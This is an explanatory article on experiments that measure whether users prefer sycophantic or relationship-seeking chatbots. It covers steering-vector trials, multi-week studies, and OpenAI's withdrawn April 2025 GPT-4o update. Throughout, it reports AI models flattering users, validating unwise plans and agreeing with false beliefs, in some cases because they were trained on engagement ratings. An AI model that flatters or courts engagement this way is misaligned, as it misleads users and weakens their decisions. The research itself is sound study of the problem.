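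Caprini and colleagues adapt this method by asking participants to rate each answer according to the type of answers they want from an AI assistant. They also pay participants for accurate answers and give them an incentive to report honestly how likely they think the AI is to be correct. Participants must pass three attention checks, including one on how their ratings affect the AI's answers. These checks matter because an incentive can't influence people who haven't understood it.

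The incentive may still be weaker than it was for the recruiters. Kessler and colleagues deliberately offered no reward except the résumés, so anyone who spent half an hour on the task probably wanted them. Prolific participants expect payment and may not care what an AI assistant would say to them. Caprini and colleagues also plan to measure how much participants would pay for an AI that fits their ratings, which should give some indication of whether they value one.

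The items that people rate must also resemble something they might want. When Kessler and colleagues repeated their study with employers at the University of Pittsburgh, a one-point increase in a candidate's grade average raised interest by only 0.27 points, compared with 2.20 in the original study. The researchers think the effect was smaller because many of the employers needed graduates in particular subjects and saw mostly unsuitable résumés. A third of the résumés got the lowest rating. If people would never ask an assistant SAT questions, their ratings of SAT answers could be similarly uninformative about what they want from it.

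Rewarding people in this way also changes what they are rating. Someone may enjoy an answer that agrees with them but not want an assistant that always does so. The ratings that developers collect from ordinary users are more likely to reflect the enjoyment, so those users might rate agreement higher than participants do under this incentive. The incentive also doesn't rule out demand effects, as Kessler and colleagues acknowledge, because participants still know they are in a study.

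### The regression and its precision

The main planned regression predicts the rating that participant i gives to the AI's answer on question q:

rating = aᵢ + b_q + c₁(agrees, wrong) + c₂(agrees, correct) + c₃(disagrees, correct) + error

Each term in brackets is 1 for answers of that kind and 0 for the rest. Wrong answers that disagree have no term of their own, so c₁, c₂ and c₃ measure how much higher each of the other kinds scores than they do. Caprini and colleagues will analyse ratings given before raters learn the truth separately from those given after.

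The terms aᵢ and b_q are fixed effects, which give each participant and each question a separate baseline. A participant who gives everything four stars has a high aᵢ, and a question on which all the AI's answers seem poor has a low b_q. The regression estimates the other coefficients from how ratings differ from these baselines.

Kessler and colleagues increased the share of variation explained by their regression on the likelihood of accepting a job from 12% to 49% by adding a fixed effect for each recruiter. The standard error for the effect of grades fell from 0.150 to 0.120, because differences in how generously recruiters rated candidates no longer added noise.

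Fixed effects do not account for whether each participant got each question right. This is a problem for c₁, because its baseline combines answers from participants who were right with answers from participants who were wrong in a different way from the AI. Suppose that, in the invented example, participants who were right give a wrong AI only 0.5 stars after learning the truth, instead of 1. The taste for agreement among mistaken participants is still 0.5 stars, but c₁ would be about 0.85 for the more agreeable AI and 0.74 for the less agreeable one, because the lower ratings from participants who were right reduce the baseline. Adding a term for whether the participant was right would fix this.

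The difference c₂ − c₃ compares agreeing and disagreeing answers that are both correct, but it may not isolate the preference for agreement. Participants who saw an agreeing answer were right, and those who saw a disagreeing one were wrong. Whether a participant was right was not randomized, and people may rate an AI differently after getting a question right. The cleanest estimate of a preference for agreement therefore comes from mistaken participants who see either their own wrong answer or a different wrong one.

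The experiment should produce 24,000 ratings, but these are less informative than one rating each from 24,000 people would be. Fixed effects account for some people rating more generously than others, but not for some people liking agreement more. Someone who particularly likes agreement will rate most of the agreeing answers higher than the regression predicts. Caprini and colleagues therefore cluster the standard errors by participant, which means adding up each person's errors before squaring them. If the regression underestimates ten of someone's ratings by 0.3 stars each, treating the errors as independent gives 10 × 0.3², or 0.9. Adding them first gives 3², or 9, so the estimated uncertainty is larger.

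Before collecting data, researchers usually work out the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the study would have a good chance of finding. With the usual targets of an 80% chance and a 5% significance level, it is:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

Caprini and colleagues give a figure of 0.14 standard deviations for the difference between wrong answers that agree and wrong answers that disagree, among people who know the truth. If they used the usual targets, they expect a standard error of about 0.05. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, that figure is about a fifth of a star.

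The smallest effect in their pilot was 0.62 standard deviations, more than four times as large, so the full experiment should easily detect an effect of similar size. Small pilots often exaggerate effects, so there is good reason to plan for a smaller one. A true effect of 0.07 standard deviations would have only about a 29% chance of reaching significance. An estimate near zero would still be informative, because its 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.1 standard deviations on either side.

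### Letting some choices count

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* used a simpler incentive and does have results. In March 2026, 1,510 people each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest or what tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide right away or to talk first, for up to four minutes, with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same prompt, except that the sycophantic one's added, "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, also chosen at random.

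After each conversation and decision, participants rated how useful and enjoyable the chatbot was, then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants. A choice affected participants only if it was carried out, so they had no reason to ask for a chatbot they didn't want.

| | More sycophantic, compared with ordinary | GPT-5.2, compared with GPT-4o |
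|---|---|---|
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |
| Usefulness, 1–5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, 1–5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |

Participants were slightly less likely to want the more sycophantic chatbot again. The difference was not significant at the 5% level, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.1 to 0.1 percentage points, so the extra sycophancy almost certainly did not increase demand meaningfully. Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and both differences were small but statistically significant. Adding fixed effects for participants and tasks barely changed these results.

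Participants had a real but tiny incentive to report their true preferences. Each made about six of these choices, so any one choice had roughly a 1 in 600 chance of being carried out. Even if having the preferred chatbot were worth 50 cents to someone, a careless choice would cost them less than a tenth of a cent on average. Careless answers tend to shrink the measured difference between two chatbots. But participants clearly preferred GPT-5.2, so not all of their answers were careless.

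Participants also didn't know what the different chatbot would be like. About 65% asked for the same one, and the rest may have disliked it or just been curious about another. When a request for a different chatbot counted, the participant got both the other prompt and the other model, so the choice didn't directly measure whether people preferred more or less sycophancy.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, tending to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 tasks. As in Naveed and Fain's study, making an agreeable chatbot even more agreeable did not make people like it more, and the researchers suggest that current models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users want. They didn't include a less sycophantic version, so they couldn't test whether people would miss the flattery.

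### What the chatbots did to decisions

The effects on decisions suggest one reason for the lower ratings. Without a chatbot, the choices of people with opposite leanings differed by 1.03 standard deviations. Only the ordinary chatbot significantly reduced this gap, by 0.22. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

The ordinary chatbot therefore changed people's minds more, and participants liked it at least as much. They may have valued the information it gave them. The more sycophantic chatbot's arguments were more one-sided, so participants may have rated it less useful because it gave them less information, not because they disliked encouragement. Those who used it became more certain of their decisions than those who used the ordinary one, yet rated it less useful, so they apparently wanted more from the conversation than to feel confident.

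Most of the tasks also involved real money, which gave participants a reason to want good advice. People describing a quarrel with a friend aren't paid for getting good advice, and their self-image is more at stake than when they estimate a tax bill. So the preference for a supportive adviser in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues is compatible with this result.

A separate question measured when people wanted to talk to an AI. Before finding out whether they would get a chatbot for a task, participants chose between having an AI conversation about that task and having one about a later task. The researchers again carried out a choice for a random 1% of participants. Participants answered before the conversation, so their answers couldn't reflect a reaction to the chatbot they were about to use.

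Participants asked for AI more often in complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often in moral ones. They rated the conversation as more useful and enjoyable when they had asked for AI, whichever chatbot they got. There was no sign that they asked for it more in tasks where it would push them further towards their initial leaning. This suggests that they mainly wanted help with difficult decisions. But they could choose only which task to discuss, not whether to open a chatbot in the first place, which may have more to do with wanting company or reassurance.

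## Varying the dose of a trait over weeks of use

Most of the experiments so far compared two or more versions of a chatbot in a single sitting. Such a comparison can't show whether a trait becomes more appealing as it gets stronger, or whether people still like it after a month. Kirk and colleagues designed their steering-vector trials to measure both. They varied relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, confiding in users and showing an interest in them. In PRISM-X, relationship-seeking was associated with higher ratings, but nobody controlled how much of it each conversation contained, so the study couldn't show that it caused them. The steering trials randomly assigned how relationship-seeking each participant's chatbot was.

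### Training the vector

The researchers used the open model Llama-3.1-70B because steering requires access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Three language models wrote a total of about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking answer with a relationship-avoiding answer to the same conversation.

Training left the model itself unchanged and adjusted only the vector v, a list of numbers to add to the activations at one layer. The aim was to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the examples:

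loss = −log σ(0.1 × d × [L(seeking) − L(avoiding)])

L(answer) = log(probability of the answer with d × v added / probability without it)

Here σ is the same function that turned scores into probabilities in the earlier regressions, and d is +1 or −1 at random. Training adds the vector v when d is +1 and subtracts it when d is −1. The loss falls if adding v favours the relationship-seeking answer, or if subtracting it favours the relationship-avoiding answer. If adding v doubles the probability of the relationship-seeking answer and halves that of the other, the difference in brackets is log 2 − log ½, or 1.39, and the loss is 0.626, compared with 0.693 for a vector that has no effect. Because training uses both signs, the same vector can strengthen or weaken the trait.

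In the experiments, a multiplier λ sets the dose:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × v

With λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. Setting λ to 1 adds one copy of the vector, 0.5 adds half a copy, and −1 subtracts one copy. Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors, using different layers and two sizes of model, and chose the one that best balanced a strong effect on relationship-seeking with coherent answers.

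### Why the researchers didn't use prompts

A prompt can ask a model to be slightly friendly or very friendly, but the model may not treat these as evenly spaced steps. The researchers wrote prompts for different levels of relationship-seeking, gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and had an automated grader score the answers from 1 to 10. One unit of λ raised the steered Llama's score by 2.39 points. An equivalent step in the prompts raised Claude's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. This comparison is not entirely fair to prompts, because the two methods were tested on different models.

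The better argument for steering is that users can't easily undo it. Someone with a cold chatbot may ask it to be friendlier, and if it complies, the difference between the experiment's groups shrinks. The people who ask are also likely the ones who care most about the trait. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who changed their minds midway through a conversation and asked the model, for example, to "act more like a tool". These requests moved the steered model's score by less than 0.25 points but lowered prompted models' scores by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

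That test used multipliers of 1.5 and −1.5, which are stronger than any in the main trials, so milder doses may be easier to override. The unsteered Llama was about as easy to override as the prompted models, so the main analysis leaves out λ = 0 and compares positive multipliers with negative ones.

### Calibrating the dose

Before the trials, 297 people in a calibration study read conversations produced with different values of the multiplier λ, had conversations of their own, and rated the chatbot on six scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. They also rated its coherence and how much they liked it. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, while coherence showed no significant linear trend.

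The calibration study found that perceived friendliness rose in a straight line with λ. So if users like λ = 1 no more than λ = 0.5, preference must have levelled off for some reason other than the vector no longer making the chatbot seem friendlier.

Incoherent answers are one possible cause, but a linear trend could miss their effect because it could stay flat even if answers became less coherent at both ends of the range. The researchers therefore also fitted curves and dropped the multipliers of ±1.5, which had lowered scores on standard benchmarks. Within the remaining range, most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's.

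### The trials and the shape of the effect

Both trials randomly assigned UK adults to one of five multipliers (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to discuss either their emotional wellbeing or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. In the four-week trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday. After each of the 20 conversations, they rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. In the single-exposure trial, 1,506 other people used the chatbot in one session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

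Over the four weeks, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ of 0.5 and 1) 7.4 points higher for engagingness (95% CI 5.35 to 9.45) and 5.4 points higher for likeability (95% CI 3.42 to 7.46) than the relationship-avoiding versions (λ of −0.5 and −1). For helpfulness, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −1.85 to 2.29, so any gain in perceived usefulness was probably small.

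These are averages over two doses on each side. To estimate the effect at each dose, the researchers fitted a cubic polynomial:

f(λ) = b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

With only b₁, the effect would be a straight line, with each extra unit of the trait adding the same number of points. A negative b₂ bends the line downwards at both ends, and the cubic term, b₃, lets the two ends bend differently. For engagingness and likeability, b₁ was positive, and b₂ and b₃ were negative. Appeal was highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1, so users preferred a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot to a very relationship-seeking one.

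The 7.4-point comparison could not have revealed this peak. The average of λ is 0.75 on the positive side and −0.75 on the negative side, while λ² has the same average on both. Subtracting one side from the other gives:

difference = 1.5b₁ + 1.125b₃

The difference does not depend on the quadratic coefficient b₂, so two experiments could both find a difference of 7.4 points even if users in one liked the strongest dose best and users in the other strongly preferred a moderate dose.

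The position of the peak is uncertain. A cubic curve with a baseline has four adjustable numbers, which is nearly enough to fit any pattern across five doses. The trial tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be at 0.3 or 0.7. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score answers from 100 models, the median model released in 2025 fell in the first of these gaps, about as relationship-seeking as the steered Llama at λ = 0.28. If that is right, typical chatbots were already fairly close to the dose that users liked best, and making them much more relationship-seeking could have made them less appealing.

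### A model for twenty ratings per person

The four-week trial produced 37,556 ratings on each scale from 1,996 people. To analyse them, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, which in slightly simplified form predicts participant i's rating after session t:

rating = b₀ + b₁λᵢ + b₂λᵢ² + b₃λᵢ³ + b₄t + b₅(λᵢ × t) + topic and memory terms + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢt + error

The terms have the following meanings:

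- b₀ is the baseline rating.
- b₁, b₂ and b₃ describe the dose curve.
- b₄ is the change in rating from one session to the next when λ is zero.
- b₅ is how much that change depends on the dose. If it is negative, strongly relationship-seeking versions lose appeal over time compared with the others.
- u₀ᵢ is a random intercept, which lets each participant rate more or less generously than average.
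- u₁ᵢ is a random slope, which lets each participant's ratings rise or fall faster than average.
- The error is whatever remains, such as a bad mood on one day.

The model includes terms for topic and memory, so each can have its own effect, change the effect of the dose, and change the trend over time.

Giving each participant a fixed effect, as Caprini and colleagues plan to do, would not work here because each participant had the same λ throughout, so the fixed effects would absorb the effect of the dose. Random intercepts avoid this by assuming that participants' baselines follow a bell curve, which doesn't depend on the dose because the researchers assigned the dose at random.

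Like clustered standard errors, the random terms also account for the similarity between one person's ratings. The published interval for engagingness extends about 2 points either side of 7.4, but it would extend only about 0.6 points if the ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of 25.

### How the appeal changed over a month

After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, a sign of habituation, meaning that people respond less to something as they get used to it. But slightly more than half of the narrowing came from ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session.

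Both leads are causal effects, because who had which version was random throughout. The later lead is the effect on people who have already had 19 conversations with the same version. The chatbots' appeal faded over the month, but the difference in helpfulness did not change significantly. People who discussed their emotions at first found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy did, and this advantage also faded, so the fading was not specific to relationship-seeking.

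In the model, the effect of λ can change over time, so the most appealing dose can change too. In this invented example, b₂ and b₃ are both −4 throughout, while the coefficient on λ falls from 10 at the first session to 6 at the twentieth. The table shows each version's rating compared with the unsteered model's at the same session.

| Multiplier | Session 1 | Session 20 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −6 |
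| −0.5 | −5.5 | −3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 | +2 | −2 |
| Positive minus negative doses | 10.5 | 4.5 |

The bottom row is close to the real leads of about 11 and 4 points. In the invented data, the strongest version goes from slightly more engaging than the unsteered model to slightly less engaging. By session 20, the two positive doses together are no better than the unsteered model, and the lead of 4.5 points exists only because people dislike the cold versions. The real lead of 4 points could have the same explanation. As in the study by Naveed and Fain, a developer who wants to make an ordinary chatbot friendlier needs to compare the friendlier versions with the ordinary one.

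The model also assumes that ratings change by the same amount every session. If the trend continued, the remaining lead would disappear after about 11 more sessions. But people often get used to things quickly at first and then more slowly, so the lead could instead level off at a few points.

### Enjoying the chatbot and wanting more of it

Other measures of preference did not fade in the same way. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month for all versions, but more steeply for the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than a steadily growing attachment.

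At the end of the trial, people who had used relationship-seeking versions also reported a 5.8-point stronger intention to seek companionship from AI in future, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. A company that tracked only enjoyment would conclude that the trait was losing its effect, even though these intentions might mean it was still creating demand.

The researchers also let participants choose between finishing the study immediately and first spending a little time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. This rate did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other doses. Saying goodbye may therefore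 reflect politeness or curiosity as well as attachment.

### People who left before the end

Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 completed the final session. That dropout rate is low for a month of daily tasks, but it can still bias the later results if the people who leave differ from those who stay.

Suppose that 9% of each group leaves by session 20. In the relationship-seeking group, the people who leave find the chatbot cloying and would have rated it 30 points lower than those who stay. In the relationship-avoiding group, people leave for unrelated reasons such as illness. The average rating in the relationship-seeking group is then 0.09 × 30, or 2.7 points, higher than if everyone had stayed, so a 4-point lead for that group at session 20 would have been only 1.3 points.

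Kirk and colleagues found no difference in attrition between the groups. This is reassuring, but as the example shows, the same number of people can leave each group for different reasons. The mixed-effects model gives some further protection because it also uses the ratings people gave before they left, including any that were already low. The researchers also repeated the analysis with inverse probability weighting, which gives extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. Someone with an estimated 80% chance of staying counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 people. The results held, although neither method can correct for reasons for leaving that aren't reflected in the data.

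Staying in the trial is also a poor measure of preference. Participants were paid £12 an hour, plus a bonus for each week they completed, so many would have come back to a chatbot they didn't like. Measuring who returns without being paid would require a live product.

### One conversation compared with a month

The researchers ran the single-exposure trial to find out what difference repeated use makes. The odds that people would say goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session (odds ratio 2.02). The researchers recruited both groups in the same way from the same pool, but they did not assign people to the two trials at random, and people who take part in a month of daily conversations may be more interested in AI than those who take part in a single session.

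The effect of the dose is more trustworthy, because each trial randomised it. Relationship-seeking versions raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points in the four-week trial and by a non-significant 1.3 points in the single-exposure trial. The difference between these effects is still hard to interpret. Participants in the four-week trial reported their intention right after their last conversation, while those in the single-exposure trial did so about a month after their only one. The effect may have been larger in the four-week trial because people had more conversations, because they had talked to the chatbot more recently, or because the two trials had different participants, who responded differently.

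An experimenter could measure the effect of repetition by recruiting everyone for a month, randomly assigning each person a number of conversations, and scheduling everyone's last conversation for the same day. The fall in engagingness from 11 to 4 points comes from the four-week trial alone, so differences between trials can't explain it.

### A precise dose of several traits

The vector gives researchers fine control over how far they change the model, but it may change more than one trait. When Kirk and colleagues tested the steered model on sycophancy benchmarks, its average score rose steadily from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ. If the score rose linearly, it was on average about 26 percentage points higher at the trials' positive doses than at their negative ones. The 7.4-point lead and the drop in appeal at the highest dose could therefore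 each come from companionship, sycophancy or both.

Other ways of making a model friendlier have similar side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, and their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Versions trained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals, which suggests that warmth, not retraining in general, caused the errors. An experiment that compared a warm model with its original would therefore test the effect of lower accuracy as well as warmth.

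Testing more doses of the same vector would not separate the effects of relationship-seeking and sycophancy, because the two traits rise together at every dose. The earlier calculation with several prompts worked because the prompts changed sycophancy and detail in different proportions. A researcher could train a second vector for sycophancy and vary the two vectors independently in a factorial design. Each combination would still need a manipulation check, since vectors that are mathematically separate may not have separate effects on what the model writes.

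Relationship-seeking combines several behaviours. Users might enjoy a chatbot's jokes but dislike its claims to have had a childhood, and an experiment that uses one vector to increase both would measure only the net effect. Preference could peak at a moderate dose because jokes appeal even in small amounts, while invented memories become off-putting only when they are frequent. Kirk and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare the peak to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human.

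### Three weeks of advice from a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a longer trial that varied sycophancy directly. The researchers recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, so some of the chatbot's approval was probably undeserved.

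To produce the neutral version, GPT-4o first answered without any instruction about which side to take, and was then asked to remove any remaining validating language. This control is more carefully designed than an unmodified chatbot, but the sycophantic answers did not go through a second step. Reber and colleagues found that rewriting often changes more than the intended attribute, so the neutral answers may also have differed from the sycophantic ones in length or fluency.

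Participants consistently felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one. They also found its conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Unlike engagingness in the steering trial, the feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, and grew faster with the sycophantic version. Most other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues. Users can find a chatbot less exciting over time while feeling increasingly understood by it, although people in the steering trial also came to feel less understood and connected. The choice of control may also matter. People in the steering trial gradually warmed to a deliberately cold chatbot, and opinions of a neutral adviser have less room to improve. The sycophancy trial also had only 12 sessions, all about personal problems, and people may welcome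 validation for longer when discussing those.

The main preference measure was participants' weekly ratings of how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from people close to them. They generally favoured people, but on a seven-point scale the gap was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial.

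A smaller gap could mean that the chatbot had become more attractive or other people less attractive. Participants in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Part of their preference may therefore reflect disappointment with other people.

The researchers also estimated how much of the change in the gap each possible mediator explained. Feeling understood accounted for 59%, perceived helpfulness for 48% and positive mood for 34%. These figures add up to 141%, so they must overlap. The researchers also did not randomise the mediators, so people who already wanted advice from a chatbot may have been quicker to feel understood by it.

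About 16% of people in the AI groups did not complete all 12 sessions. The researchers used full-information maximum likelihood, which fits the model to the data each person provided instead of dropping anyone with gaps. This method assumes that the chance of a missing answer depends only on information in the dataset. Their weekly models had random intercepts but no random slopes, so the intervals for the trends may be too narrow if people differed a lot in how their preferences changed over time.

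### What a choice after three messages can show

The same paper reports the three-way choice described earlier, in which 54.6% of 500 people picked the sycophantic AI. Each person had exchanged three messages about a personal problem with each AI, and the AIs appeared as A, B and C in random order.

The share who chose the sycophantic AI was 10 standard errors above the one third expected if people had chosen at random (with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 59%. Everyone who chose the sycophantic AI preferred it to both the neutral and the challenging one, so a majority preferred it to each, and the result can't have come from two similar alternatives splitting the vote. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a significant difference.

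After three messages, users can tell how a chatbot talks but not whether its advice works. Many people who picked the sycophantic AI said one reason was that it was easy to talk to, which users can judge immediately. People who picked the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice, which users may value more as they see the consequences of their decisions.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The sycophantic AI's share was 54.6% and the other two averaged 22.7% each, so its odds against the average alternative were about 2.4 to 1. If this advantage, measured in log-odds, shrank by 62%, as the lead in engagingness did over 20 sessions in the steering trial, the odds would fall to about 1.4 to 1 and the sycophantic AI's share to about 41%. It would still be the most popular choice if the other two split the remainder evenly, but most people would prefer one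 of the alternatives.

That is only an illustration, because the two studies involved different traits and measures. The three-week trial gives some reason to expect less fading, since the sycophantic adviser kept its advantage over the neutral one. But each participant in that trial used only one style, so they couldn't compare it with the others. Researchers could test lasting preference more directly by letting people try all three styles and switch freely between them for several weeks, then recording which one they were still using at the end.

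## Tests on live users and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that runs a chatbot can observe whether users return to it without being paid to. The usual method is an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives some users a new version of the model and others the current one, then compares the two groups' behavior. OpenAI ran such tests before it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. It withdrew the update within days of releasing it because the model was too sycophantic.

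### How OpenAI released and withdrew the update

OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from that April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

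The company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style.
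- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

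Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that the company had tested a handful of candidate models on users. Four employees said users preferred the responses of one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it anyway.

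OpenAI has said publicly that the test users' signals were positive and that it looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in its A/B tests. A spokesperson also told the reporters that the company considers whether users return. Only the four employees claimed that HH itself made users more likely to return each day, and the article gives no figure for the increase.

### What an A/B test of an update measures

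Suppose a company gives 50,000 users its current model and another 50,000 an update, and 60% of the first group and 61% of the second return the next day. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40/50,000 + 0.61 × 0.39/50,000), or about 0.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points, so the update very probably made users more likely to return.

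Testing several candidates and choosing the best one exaggerates its advantage. If five candidates were all as good as the current model, chance would make the best of them look about a quarter of a point better, on average, with groups of this size. A company can correct for this by testing the winner again on new users.

Even a perfect estimate would measure only the effect of the whole GPT-4o update. The update changed several things at once, so a higher return rate could have come from better memory, fresher information, flattery or any combination of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, and conclude that users liked flattery too much. The A/B test can't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. Flattery could even have lowered the return rate while the other changes raised it by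 more.

A factorial test could separate these explanations. The company would train the update twice, once as planned and once with a penalty for sycophantic answers, and make two matching versions of the old model. It would then randomly assign users to all four. These next-day return rates are invented:

| | Low sycophancy | High sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the other changes | 60.0% | 60.2% |
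| With the other changes | 60.8% | 61.0% |

An A/B test would compare only the first and last of these models, which differ by 1 point. The full table shows that sycophancy added 0.2 points and the other changes added 0.8. The researchers would still need a manipulation check, because a penalty for sycophancy might also make answers shorter or colder.

An ablation test takes fewer resources. It compares the full update with a version that lacks one component, such as the reward based on thumbs ratings. This shows what the component contributes when all the others are present, which can differ from what it does alone. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. For example, if two changes each add 1 point to a sycophancy score on their own but 5 points together, testing them separately would suggest a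 total of 2 points, while removing either one from the full update would lower the score by 4.

Meta has published live tests in which it changed only one thing. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's social AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One test compared two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same data with different reinforcement-learning methods. One method produced 1.52% more "engagement breadth", the average share of periods in the test week when a user was active. The same approach would work for testing a reward signal suspected of encouraging flattery.

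OpenAI could have run a similar comparison when it made its emergency change to the system prompt. If it had first given the new prompt to a random half of the people using the update, both groups would have used a model with the same memory, data and training. The prompt might have changed more than sycophancy, but the two versions of the chatbot would have differed much less than the old and new models did.

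### Why test users and public critics could disagree

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the A/B testers liked HH but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Both can be true because a model that slightly pleases most people can have a higher average rating even if it strongly annoys a few, who are the most likely to complain publicly. Nobody has published figures on how many users disliked the update.

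OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. If GG was the control in the A/B tests, as seems likely, the tests compared two sycophantic models and couldn't show whether users would have preferred either to a model that flattered them less.

### Who leaves a rating

Thumbs-up ratings are voluntary, so the people who leave them are not a random sample of users. Randomly assigning users to models doesn't solve this, because the model can affect who leaves a rating.

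In this invented example, 70% of users are satisfied with each of two models. With the old model, 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 2% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, so 70% of the ratings are positive. The new model ends its answers with warm compliments, which prompt 4% of satisfied users to click thumbs-up, while the rate among dissatisfied users stays at 2%. Now 82% of the ratings are positive, although users are no more satisfied.

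An early live test had the same weakness. *Alquist 2.0* (2020) describes a chatbot built for an Amazon competition. Its developers compared a short opening conversation with a longer one, but included only the 1,789 dialogues that users had rated. The two versions got nearly identical results. If the longer opening had made bored users leave without rating the conversation, the comparison would have missed them.

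Meta found further problems when it trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions. Users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly farewells were common. A model trained on such ratings may learn that flattery earns approval when users were approving of the whole conversation. Nie and colleagues decided these signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and used them only to help select training examples.

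A company can reduce the problem by asking a random sample of users for a rating and counting how many refuse in each group. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, asks users to rate 5% of responses. But 84.3% of the ratings it receives are the maximum four stars, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

### Chai's tests of engagement and retention

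Chai was already training chatbots on signs of user engagement two years before the GPT-4o update. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues describe the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels, and trained a separate reward model on users' past behaviour. For each message, the chatbot generated four replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

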